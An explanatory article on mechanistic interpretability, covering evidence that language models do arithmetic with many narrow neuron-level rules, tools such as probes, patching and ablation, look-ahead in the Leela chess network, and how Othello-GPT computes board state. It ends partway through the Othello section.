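# Bag-of-heuristics mechanisms in neural networks, and whether game-playing agents can be tested for them

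## What it means for a network to work by many narrow rules

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the outputs match a large body of examples, but it doesn't specify how the network should compute those outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by studying the computation inside a trained network. In a few networks that do their task well, researchers looking for a procedure have instead reported a large number of narrow rules. Each rule is useful for a small part of the inputs, and the rules' contributions add up to the right answer most of the time. Such a mechanism is commonly called a bag of heuristics. The best documented cases are arithmetic in language models and the prediction of legal moves in the board game Othello.

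### Memorised answers, partial rules and algorithms

A system that adds correctly may have memorised the sums, storing a separate answer for each input and looking it up. For all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, the table needs 90,601 entries (45,451 if 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 share one), and none of them helps with 301 + 5. Philosophers call the extreme case Blockhead, after a hypothetical system Ned Block described in 1981 that passes for intelligent by using an enormous table of inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a sceptical view that language models come close to Blockhead, or at best also use a broad set of heuristics based on shallow correlations.

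An algorithm, by contrast, is a procedure with a short description that gives the correct result for every input it covers. In column addition, for example, you add the units, carry if necessary, and repeat with the next column to the left. These few instructions work even for numbers nobody has added before.

A heuristic uses a simple feature of the input to favour some answers, without following the full correct procedure. Suppose a network has three rules that apply to 7 + 8. The first applies when one number is close to 7 and the other is close to 8, and adds a vote to every answer from 13 to 17. The second applies when exactly one of the numbers is odd, and adds a vote to every odd answer. The third applies when the sum of the numbers' final digits ends in 0 or 5, and adds a vote to every multiple of 5.

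| Candidate answer | Between 13 and 17 | Odd | Multiple of 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | | | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | | | 1 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | | 2 |
| 20 | | | 1 | 1 |

The only answer that fits all three rules is 15. Each rule determines one fact about the sum, and the network combines these facts to get the answer, though no single rule adds the numbers. Unlike table entries, the rules can also be reused. The rule about odd answers, for example, applies to half of all sums.

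The mechanisms fail in different ways. If the final-digit rule doesn't respond to this pair, 13, 15 and 17 tie at two votes each, and the network may give a wrong answer that is still odd and roughly the right size. Someone who forgets the carry in column addition gets 5. A table with the entry missing provides no information about the answer.

The three rules here are made up, but rules of the same type occur in real models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes range rules (a number or the result lies between two bounds), modulo rules (it leaves a certain remainder on division) and pattern rules (it has, say, a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place). In real models the votes are unequal and the ranges are wider than 13 to 17. For addition, the study used ranges 10 to 100 long.

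### Two definitions in use

Nikankin and colleagues attribute a language model's arithmetic to an "unordered combination" of such rules. Each rule sits in a single neuron, which detects a numerical pattern in the input and raises the scores of the answers that go with it. The combination is unordered because no rule needs another's result first. The votes in the table above could be counted in any order, whereas column addition needs the carry from the units before the tens can be finished. Some of their findings do not fit this description exactly. Certain neurons, which they call indirect heuristics, respond to only one of the two numbers and write a feature for later layers to use, without directly raising any answer's score. These neurons must act before the layers that use their output, so they imply a short sequence of steps.

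A different definition comes from a study of June 2026 on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, a heuristic is a cue that predicts the model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. Formally, if $g$ is the correct rule, then a comparison rule $f$ built on simple cues is a heuristic when there is at least one pair of quantities on which $f$ and $g$ disagree. "The larger numeral wins" picks 110 cm and is wrong. "The larger unit wins" picks 1.2 m and is right, but it would also pick 1.2 m over 500 cm. The model's preference is then approximately a weighted sum of cues,

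$$A(q_1, q_2) = \sum_j w_j \, c_j(q_1, q_2),$$

where each $c_j$ is one cue applied to the two quantities and $w_j$ is its weight.

The two definitions support claims of different strength. Nikankin and colleagues claim that particular neurons carry particular rules and that the model gets worse without those neurons. Sasaki and colleagues offer a simpler account of what the model does, and they say that the weighted sum does not uniquely identify the underlying mechanism. A network could fit their description without any neuron that corresponds to a cue.

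Under either definition, rules that sometimes fail can add up to one that never does. In the comparison task, the difference between the logarithms of the two numerals often gives the wrong answer, as does the difference between the logarithms of the two unit sizes, but the sign of their sum is always correct. Researchers disagree about whether a collection of rules that is always correct together is still a bag of heuristics or has become an algorithm. One common way to distinguish them is by length of description. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a report on a network that predicts legal Othello moves, contrasts "many independent decision rules" with an algorithm that someone could state briefly. On that view, a bag of heuristics is a mechanism in which many such rules act largely independently and their contributions sum to the output.

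### The parts of a transformer

The Othello network, the best-studied chess network and the language models in these studies are all transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. In the Othello network they are moves, and in the chess network they are the 64 squares of the board. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers.

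The residual stream connects the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its result to it, and the result stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens: it takes something from the stream at one position and adds it to the stream at another. In a sum, attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the model has to give its answer. The other component is the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron compares the current state with a fixed pattern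 of weights, its key. The better the match, the higher its activation, and the more it adds of another fixed vector, its value. For a layer whose neurons have activations $a_n$ and value vectors $\mathbf{v}_n$, the output is

$$\sum_n a_n \mathbf{v}_n.$$

Each neuron always writes along the same vector, and the input changes only how strongly it does so. A single neuron can therefore act as a rule of the form "when this pattern is present, raise the scores of these answers". Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it raises the scores of 158 and nearby numbers.

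After the last layer, the model scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of the final state with that answer's vector. This score is called a logit. Because the final state is a sum, each logit is also a sum. If $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector for answer $t$, neuron $n$ contributes $a_n(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}_n)$ to the logit of $t$, apart from a rescaling step just before the output. In a real network, this contribution plays the role of a vote in the 7 + 8 table.

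The transformer architecture makes a bag of heuristics easy to implement, but we can't tell from the architecture alone whether a given network contains one. A transformer adds up contributions whatever it computes, so even a model that ran column addition internally would produce its answer as a sum of vectors. Later layers can also build on what earlier layers wrote, which allows a procedure with several steps, up to a limit set by the number of layers.

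### Tools for reading and changing a network

Some of the tools only read a network's internal values, while others change a value and measure the effect on the output. Without such an intervention, the evidence is correlational, as Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *MURANO*, a software framework for these experiments.

A probe is a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from a network's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer to a sum out of 1,000 candidates, using the residual stream of Meta's language model Llama3-8B. The probes did well only at the final position and from layer 16 onwards. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the probe may be doing part of the computation itself. To check for the second problem, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead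 in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, trained the same probe on a copy of their network with random weights. It reached about a sixth of the accuracy it had on the trained network.

The logit lens applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and needs no training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way to watch a prediction form layer by layer. In the Othello network, it shows predictions gradually shifting from illegal to legal moves across layers. The lens can also decode a single neuron's value vector to show which answers that neuron promotes. It cannot show that information is absent from a layer, because an early layer may hold it in a form that the output step does not pick up. The tuned lens partly fixes this by learning a separate map for each layer, as *MicroLens* (2026) explains.

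Activation patching is the basic intervention. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces a single internal value with the value from a run on another input, and lets the computation continue. In the arithmetic study, the researcher might run the model on "226 − 68 =" and replace one component's activation with its activation on "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, that component carries information that affects the answer. Patching cannot show what the component does with that information, and the result depends heavily on the choice of second input. These two prompts differ in both numbers and the operator, so patching would also pick out a component that carries only the operator. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose pairs of chess positions that differ in one small detail, which changes the strong network's choice of best move but hardly affects a weaker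 network's.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero. Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons of one rule type and compared the damage on sums where the rule applies with the damage on sums where it does not. But the component's activation may rarely be zero in normal use, so some of the damage can come from putting later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, which removes whatever is specific to the current input but keeps the component's average contribution.

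Neither form of ablation can prove that a component does nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The prompts mention two people, say Mary and John, and break off as John hands something over, so the model has to supply the name Mary. Three of the model's attention heads lower the right name's score the most when patched one at a time. Yet mean ablation of all three together did not reduce the model's margin for the right name, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. Other parts of the model may be making up for the missing heads. A mechanism with many overlapping rules is prone to this problem, since the remaining rules can still produce the right answer after one is removed.

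The last measure, faithfulness, applies to a whole circuit, meaning a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. The researcher mean-ablates everything outside the circuit and asks how much performance survives. Nikankin and colleagues compute

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)},$$

where $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer, $c$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component ablated. Suppose that the full model scores 1, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.8. Then $F$ is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A high value shows that the circuit is nearly enough by itself. It does not show how the circuit works, and a bag of rules and an algorithm could score equally well. It is not a share of correct answers either: a circuit that ranked the right answer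 a very close second on every prompt would score almost 1 and get every prompt wrong.

### Why the question arises for game-playing agents

Suppose a chess network plays a knight fork, attacking the enemy king and queen at once. The network may have a rule favouring knight moves that fit this pattern, because they usually turned out well in the training games. Or it may have calculated that the king has to step out of check and the knight can then take the queen. Both processes lead to the same move, so we cannot determine from the move alone which one the network used.

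Look-ahead and pattern-matching lead to different moves when the pattern misleads, for instance when a pawn guards the forking square and can capture the knight. But a network could have a further rule for guarded squares, and another for the exceptions to that rule. With enough rules, a network without look-ahead can match good play in a great many positions, which is why researchers turn to tools that examine the network's internal computation.

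Look-ahead means computing the consequences of future moves and using them to choose the present one. Search is look-ahead that compares several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues distinguish the two. Their evidence concerns a single line, and they did not test whether the network compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers more than one sequence of moves. This is closer to search, but a network could represent two lines without choosing between them.

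The network in both studies belongs to Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. In normal use, a conventional program runs a search outside the network, and the network supplies suggestions. One of its outputs is a policy, a probability for every legal move, and a network used in this way is called a policy network. Chess programmers use "heuristic" in a different sense. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) applies the word to such networks as a whole because they guide the outside search. A network is a heuristic in this sense whatever happens inside it, so we can't infer from the label whether it looks ahead internally.

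Without outside search, the policy network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, using one pass through its 15 layers per move. Play this strong suggests that the network looks ahead internally, but its training could also explain it. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes, the policy learns to match how often a search visited each move in the training games. A network trained this way will produce moves that look like the product of search, even if it has learned only which patterns tend to go with the search's conclusions.

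A network could also look ahead in some positions and rely on simple patterns in others. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they point out that human players also judge many positions without calculating. They tested for look-ahead in difficult puzzles, where simple patterns were least likely to be enough.

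## Reading and disabling single neurons: arithmetic in language models

Most of the evidence for a bag of heuristics in arithmetic comes from one model, Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers and gets about 95% of simple calculations right. Nikankin and colleagues studied this model most closely and repeated their main experiments on the larger Llama3-70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They didn't train any of the models further on arithmetic, because they wanted to know what ordinary training on text produces.

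Each prompt has four tokens, as in "226 − 68 =". The numbers in the prompts run from 0 to 300, and division drops the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Llama3 has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce the complete answer in one step rather than digit by digit. The researchers left out calculations whose results were negative or too large for one token. To find the components involved, they used only calculations that the model got right.

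### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

The search began with activation patching on every attention head and every MLP layer, at each of the four positions. The replacement activation came from a second prompt with a different answer, and the researchers measured the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1,$$

where $r$ is the answer to the original prompt, $r'$ is the answer to the second one, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after patching. A component with no influence scores 0. With the earlier pair of prompts, "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", suppose that patching raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The first ratio is then 5. If patching also lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.2, the second ratio is 4, and the effect is 3.5. Because the measure uses ratios, a component can score highly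 even when the second answer stays very unlikely.

The results suggest roughly how the model computes "226 − 68 =". The first MLP layer works on each token separately and adds numerical features to it. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign. The heads that copy the two numbers are in layers 16 and 15, so both numbers reach the final position only about halfway through the network. When the researchers stopped the copied tokens from receiving information from earlier tokens, the circuit worked as well as before. Each head therefore copies information about a single token, and the calculation must happen in the MLP layers from 16 onwards. This agrees with the probe results, in which the answer was readable only from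 layer 16 onwards.

The circuit consists of all the MLP layers and a few attention heads, six for addition, subtraction and division and 20 for multiplication. Its faithfulness averages 0.96 and is lowest for multiplication, at 0.90. But a circuit that contains every MLP layer doesn't explain much, so the researchers patched single neurons in the later layers. Very few had a large effect. Faithfulness remained high when the researchers kept only the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each of those layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average activations.

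Over 16 layers, that makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. On average, only 54% of the neurons in either of two operators' sets appear in both, so the researchers treated the four operators as four circuits. The small number of neurons is evidence against a lookup table with one neuron for each problem, since addition alone has 90,601 pairs of numbers.

### What a single neuron responds to

To see what a neuron does, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation at the equals sign as colour on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Subtractions with the same result lie along a diagonal, so the neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180, number 12439 in layer 24, appears as a diagonal stripe that includes 226 − 68. A neuron that responds to only one of the two numbers produces horizontal or vertical stripes, which are evenly spaced if it responds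 to a remainder.

The map shows when a neuron is active. To find which answers it promotes, the researchers applied the logit lens to its value vector. For one addition neuron in layer 31, the ten highest-scoring numbers are 250 to 259, and the neuron is most active when the sum is in that region. A neuron in layer 30 responds when the model subtracts a number from itself, and it raises the score of 0 the most. The researchers call such neurons direct heuristics because they both detect a pattern and raise the scores of the answers that go with it.

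A neuron in layer 16 is an example of an indirect heuristic. It is active when one of the numbers is small, but the answers whose logits it raises most include 922, 169, 322 and 258, which have no visible connection with small numbers. Its output makes sense only if later layers use it as an input. This interpretation is more speculative than the one for direct heuristics, since neither the map nor the logit lens shows which later neurons use that output.

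A calculation such as 226 − 68 meets the conditions of many rules at once. A rule for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Of these, only 158, 168 and 178 are even and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. A rule for results with a 5 in the tens place then favours 158 over the other two.

### Assigning rules to neurons

The researchers sorted the maps into five families of rules. Range, modulo and digit-pattern rules can apply to either number or to the result. Identical-operand rules apply when the two numbers are equal. Multi-result rules occur only in division, where some neurons raise two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

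An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every rule. For example, it compared neuron 12439 with the rule "result between 150 and 180". Of the 45,451 subtractions without a negative result, 4,216 meet this rule. The procedure ranks all the subtractions by how much the neuron contributes to the right answer, which is its activation multiplied by the score its value vector gives to that answer. For indirect heuristics, it ranks them by activation alone. It then counts how many of the top 4,216 meet the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, which here means 2,530 subtractions, the neuron gets the rule as a label. One neuron can have several labels.

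This procedure assigned at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. A match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. A neuron with no relation to the result would still score about 0.09 on the range rule above, because 9% of subtractions meet the condition. On the rule "the first number is even", it would score about 0.5, not far below the threshold of 0.6. The researchers chose that threshold by estimating false and missed matches by hand. There are also many rules to try, since the modulo family alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each number it can apply to. It would help to know how many unimportant neurons pass the same threshold.

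The labels are also approximate. The layer-31 neuron that favours 250 to 259 has three labels, none of which describes its behaviour exactly: a result between 240 and 270, a result between 250 and 300, and a result with a 5 in the tens place.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried the same kind of matching and got a much lower figure. They could label only 66, or about 20%, of the 320 most influential neurons for addition in Llama3-8B, with numbers up to 999. Their list had just 30 rules, one for each possible digit in the ones, tens and hundreds place of the result. It had no rules for the two input numbers or for remainders other than the last digit, so a lower rate was likely. The result therefore does not refute the 91%, but it shows how much the percentage depends on the list of rules.

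The unlabelled neurons still carried information about the digits. A linear classifier given all 320 activations identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. So a fact about the answer can be easy to read from a group of neurons even when few of them individually match it. This is a problem for any account that gives each rule its own neuron.

### Disabling the rules

A neuron's label describes its activity, and an intervention is needed to confirm that the neuron applies the labelled rule. If certain neurons apply the rule "the first number is even", removing them should make the model more likely to get 226 − 68 wrong than 225 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues ran this test for each rule, on 100 calculations that met its condition and 100 that didn't. On the matching calculations, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most rules, accuracy fell less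 on the other calculations.

Even with every neuron for the rule disabled, the model got about two thirds of the matching calculations right. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to all the calculations their label covers, so removing them doesn't affect the ones they miss. Several unrelated rules also support each calculation, and the others can be enough when one is removed. A bag of heuristics should behave like this, but so should any mechanism with enough redundancy.

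Their second test disabled the neurons for several rules at once. For each calculation, the researchers listed the rules that its two numbers and its answer satisfy, and zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they zeroed the same number of neurons from rules that the calculation does not satisfy. In all four models, zeroing the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more than the control did. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is the best evidence that the labels are not arbitrary, because arbitrary labels would have given no difference between the two conditions.

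Some of that difference is unsurprising, though. The researchers had to know that the answer was 158 to select the neurons, and many of the neurons they selected raise the score of 158. Removing them would lower that score whatever had activated them. The test identifies neurons that help produce the answer, but it doesn't show why they respond to two numbers that differ by 158. A neuron in layer 24 could work from the two numbers directly, or it could respond to their difference after earlier layers have computed it.

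Du and colleagues also tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. Their method ranks the 320 neurons by their weight in the classifier for each digit. To turn a final 6 into a 7, they zeroed the top 50 neurons for 6 and set the top 50 neurons for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. In their example, the model then answers 137 to "120 + 16 =". Across all pairs of digits, this worked 81.4% of the time for the ones place and 68.1% for the tens place, but only 39.0% for the hundreds place, even with 100 neurons. The 320 neurons are also necessary for addition, since zeroing them all reduced accuracy on sums from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect.

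Such specific control is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes. But the control didn't work equally well for all digits. Changing a final 0 to a 2 succeeded 95.2% of the time, while changing it to a 4 succeeded only 29.9% of the time, and digits 4 or 5 apart were generally harder to exchange than neighbouring digits. If each digit had its own separate rule, the distance between digits should make little difference. Du and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from how the model represents numbers, in a way similar to the trigonometric account of addition.

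### Wrong answers and earlier stages of training

A bag of heuristics could fail because it has no suitable rules for some calculations, or because its rules give too little support to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The ones it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, which counts against a shortage of rules, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer's score. They conclude that the model errs mainly because its rules promote the right answer too weakly.

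The difference is small, and the comparison is incomplete because the researchers measured only the support for the right answer. The model gives the answer with the highest score, so support for wrong answers matters just as much. If the rules in the earlier example supported 168 more strongly than 158, the model would get the calculation wrong however much support 158 had. Du and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the neurons are at fault. They applied their steering method to 388 sums where the model had the last digit wrong, and corrected 213. The method can't be used as a repair, however, because someone has to supply the right digit first.

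The same rules might also have replaced an earlier mechanism during training. This can be tested in Pythia-6.9B because its developers published copies from many points in its training. Nikankin and colleagues studied the copies from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The final set of rule neurons builds up gradually. At each stage the model also has rule neurons that later lose their role, but those that last until the end account for an average of 79% of what the rules contribute. Removing the neurons that matched a calculation did as much damage at the early stages as at the end, so there was no sign that the model had first relied mainly on a different mechanism.

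This evidence comes from Pythia-6.9B, which is poor at arithmetic. Even after training, it gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It does best on division, at 75%, but half of the division prompts have the answer 0. The experiments use only calculations that the model gets right, so the subtraction results come from a small and unusual sample. A model that becomes good at arithmetic could develop differently, and the study has no comparable series of training checkpoints for Llama3.

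### How far the findings depend on tokens and categories

The single-token answers also limit the findings. People add one digit at a time, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit may use a different method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied such a model, Gemma 2 9B, in *Modular Arithmetic*. Given "347 + 231 =", it first has to produce only the 5 of 578 and can leave the other digits for later steps. They found a large group of neurons in its later layers that were sensitive to the hundreds digits and a smaller group for the tens, but none for the units. Gemma is therefore doing a different task at that step from Llama3, so results about one model don't automatically apply to the other.

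The choice of rule families is a more basic problem, because people picked them by looking at the maps. Baeumel and colleagues also examined Llama3-8B and found a neuron in layer 23 that responds to results from 900 to 999. The classification above would call this a range rule, but the neuron could also be described as a detector for a 9 in the hundreds place. An activation map alone fits both descriptions equally well, and disabling the neuron would have the same effect under either. They found this neuron among those most sensitive to the hundreds digits, and a neuron for even results among those most sensitive to the units. They suggest that many apparent heuristics may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit. Their evidence is a small qualitative study, limited to the top 20 neurons for each digit position in each layer.

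### The same neurons for symbols, word problems and code

Llama3-8B's accuracy at multiplication depends on how the problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave it 2,520 multiplications in three formats. It got 96.9% right when they appeared as Python code, 75.4% in ordinary symbols and 65.3% as word problems. The model may have learned a separate collection of rules for each format, some better than others, or it may have one collection that some formats activate less reliably.

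To decide between these, the researchers ranked the neurons in every later layer by their effect on the answer, separately for each format, in Llama3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They took the top neurons from each ranking and kept only those that made the list for all three formats. The lists shared the largest fraction of their neurons at about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and a smaller fraction when they were longer, so the formats tend to share the neurons that matter most.

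The researchers then ran two ablation tests. In the first, they replaced every MLP neuron from layer 16 onwards, except the shared ones, with its average. For addition and subtraction, the right answer's relative score came close to its normal value with lists of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. In the second, they averaged out only the shared neurons, and the score fell quickly, although removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are both sufficient and necessary for arithmetic within the later MLP layers. The conclusion is limited to those layers because both tests leave the attention heads and the first 16 layers untouched. The score is again the normalised logit, not the share of correct answers.

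The researchers collected calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another, such as those it got right as code but wrong in symbols. They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. It also corrected about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

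Naganna and colleagues take this to mean that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, and that the formats don't have separate circuits. The transfer shows that the later layers can use the same signals in every format, but it is weaker evidence about how the model arrives at those signals. Both runs have the same right answer, and the copied neurons are among those that write it, so the experiment may simply copy a finished answer from one run to the other. Copying activations from a calculation with different numbers would help to check this, because if the model then gave that calculation's answer, the activations would be carrying the answer. The study's methods include such a condition, but its discussion of the results covers only the matched and random conditions.

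The rules assigned to the shared neurons vary more across formats than the neurons do. On average, only 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same rule families in all three formats, with 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. On a measure that also counts partial matches, agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. For multiplication it was 0.76, compared with 0.57 when the labels were shuffled at random. The agreement is statistically well above chance, but a neuron labelled as a range detector in symbols may have somewhat different labels in code.

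These results support a reusable mechanism built from narrow parts. The formats share the neurons that matter most, which they would not do if the rules belonged to particular strings of symbols. The mechanism could still be a bag of heuristics, because the definition does not require a separate bag for each format, and the shared neurons still look like detectors for ranges, remainders and digits. The reuse also covers only new ways of writing the same small calculations. Testing whether the mechanism works for larger numbers would be more informative about whether the model has something like an algorithm.

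### One addition mechanism for months and hours

Language models can reuse their arithmetic mechanisms in tasks that don't look like arithmetic, as well as across formats. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of the model, questions such as what month is six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months in a circle and could in principle answer by moving around it.

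They used a training method that finds a small part of the residual stream carrying a particular quantity, and copied only that part from one prompt to another. When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, this produced the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer February. These transfers are more informative than those between formats because the two prompts require different answers. Copying the neurons for "February" along with the activations would not explain an answer of 14.

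On some questions, the model added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month. For example, it fails to name the month twenty months after October, yet copying the relevant part into an addition can still produce the right sum, 30. For month questions that the model got wrong, Feucht and colleagues recovered the right sum in 63% of interventions.

The addition takes place mainly in the MLP of layer 18. Just before this MLP, the researchers could change either input separately and get the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after it, they mostly could not change the inputs separately, but they could change the result. They identified 28 of the layer's MLP neurons, about 0.2%, that take part in plain addition and in problems about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups that each track where the sum falls in a repeating cycle, such as one of length 2, 5 or 10.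 Each neuron is about as narrow as a modulo rule, but the set as a whole is used for all four tasks.

This may explain what the neuron for results between 150 and 180 does. It is in layer 24, six layers after Llama-3.1-8B has computed its sum. If Llama3-8B subtracts in a similar way, the neuron responds to a difference that the model has already computed and strengthens the answers near it. Many of the rules could have the same role. Among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found to be shared across formats, about four fifths of the rule labels for addition in symbols concern the result rather than the inputs. Their probes for Llama3-8B first pass 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peak at 92% only at layer 29. We'd expect this rise if the model forms a rough answer early and later neurons sharpen it.

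This remains a conjecture because the comparison involves two versions of the model and Feucht and colleagues did not study subtraction. One test would be to change the result just after layer 18 and measure how neuron 12439 responds. If it followed the changed result, it would be helping to write out an answer, whereas if it kept responding to 226 and 68, it would be applying a rule to those numbers.

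## Replacing parts of a network with written rules: Othello and comparing quantities

In Llama3-8B it was hard to tell whether a neuron applies a rule to the two numbers or responds to a result that earlier layers have already computed. This is partly because nobody knows which intermediate results the model should contain. Board games remove part of this difficulty. In Othello, the rules determine what is on every square after any list of moves. A researcher can therefore compare a neuron's activity with the true board, write down the rule the neuron seems to follow, and run the network with that rule in place of the neuron.

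### A network that predicts legal moves

Othello players take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A single move can flip discs in several directions, and the same disc can flip many times in one game.

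Othello-GPT is a transformer with about 25 million parameters and 8 layers, numbered 0 to 7. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, with no information about the board or the rules (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The version that later researchers analysed was trained on games of random legal moves, so its best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability. Training never rewarded winning, and look-ahead would not improve the network's predictions. It is interesting here because its task has a known, exact solution.

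Li and colleagues wanted to know whether such a network memorises surface statistics or builds a representation of the game. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes their check for memorisation. The network's chosen move was legal 99.99% of the time. After they retrained it on games with a quarter of the possible lines of play removed, its moves in ordinary games were still legal 99.98% of the time, although a lookup table would have failed on the missing quarter.

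They also tested whether the network represents the board. Linear probes labelling each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues traced the linear probes' errors to these labels. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours", linear probes were over 99% accurate from the end of layer 4. Nanda's team could also change a disc in the network's representation by adding a vector to the residual stream, and the network's predictions then fitted the edited board.

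The network seems to store this information only once. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained a probe on layer 5 that was 99.4% accurate, removed the directions it used, and trained a new one. The new probe was 33% accurate, which is chance for three labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the basic finding to a range of language models, using other probing methods.

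### Rules that fill in the board

The probes show that the network represents the board, but not how it computes it. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last up to 60 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time, as a person replaying the game would. Jennifer Lin and colleagues studied what it does instead in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from July 2024.

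Working out which squares are blank is the simple part of the problem. Discs never leave the board, so a square outside the centre is occupied if and only if its name has appeared in the list of moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note that accompanies the report, traces this computation to layer 0. The newest move is available directly from its token, and attention heads copy the earlier moves to the current position, with one head copying the previous move, another the move before that, and so on. This mechanism has a short description that is correct for every game, so it is closer to an algorithm than to a bag of heuristics. Lin and colleagues found it in all 50 games they examined, though they did not check whether the network also tracks blank squares in some other way.

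Colours are harder because they depend on every flip so far. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one square in one game. After layer 0, the probe rates C4 as about equally likely to be "mine" or "theirs" ("yours" in the title). After layer 1, it correctly classifies C4 as "theirs". Much of the change comes from neuron 421 in layer 1, which appears to apply a rule that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Letters label rows here and numbers label columns, so these three squares lie directly below A4.

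The rule makes sense because the opponent has just played A4, and that move often flips the discs below it. But the move may have flipped discs along row A or on a diagonal instead. In 13 of the 50 games, B4 or C4 did not belong to the opponent after A4. In six of these, one of the two squares was blank, and neuron 421 stayed inactive. In the other seven, at least one of the squares was "mine", but the neuron still fired, pushing the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake, sometimes not until layer 4.

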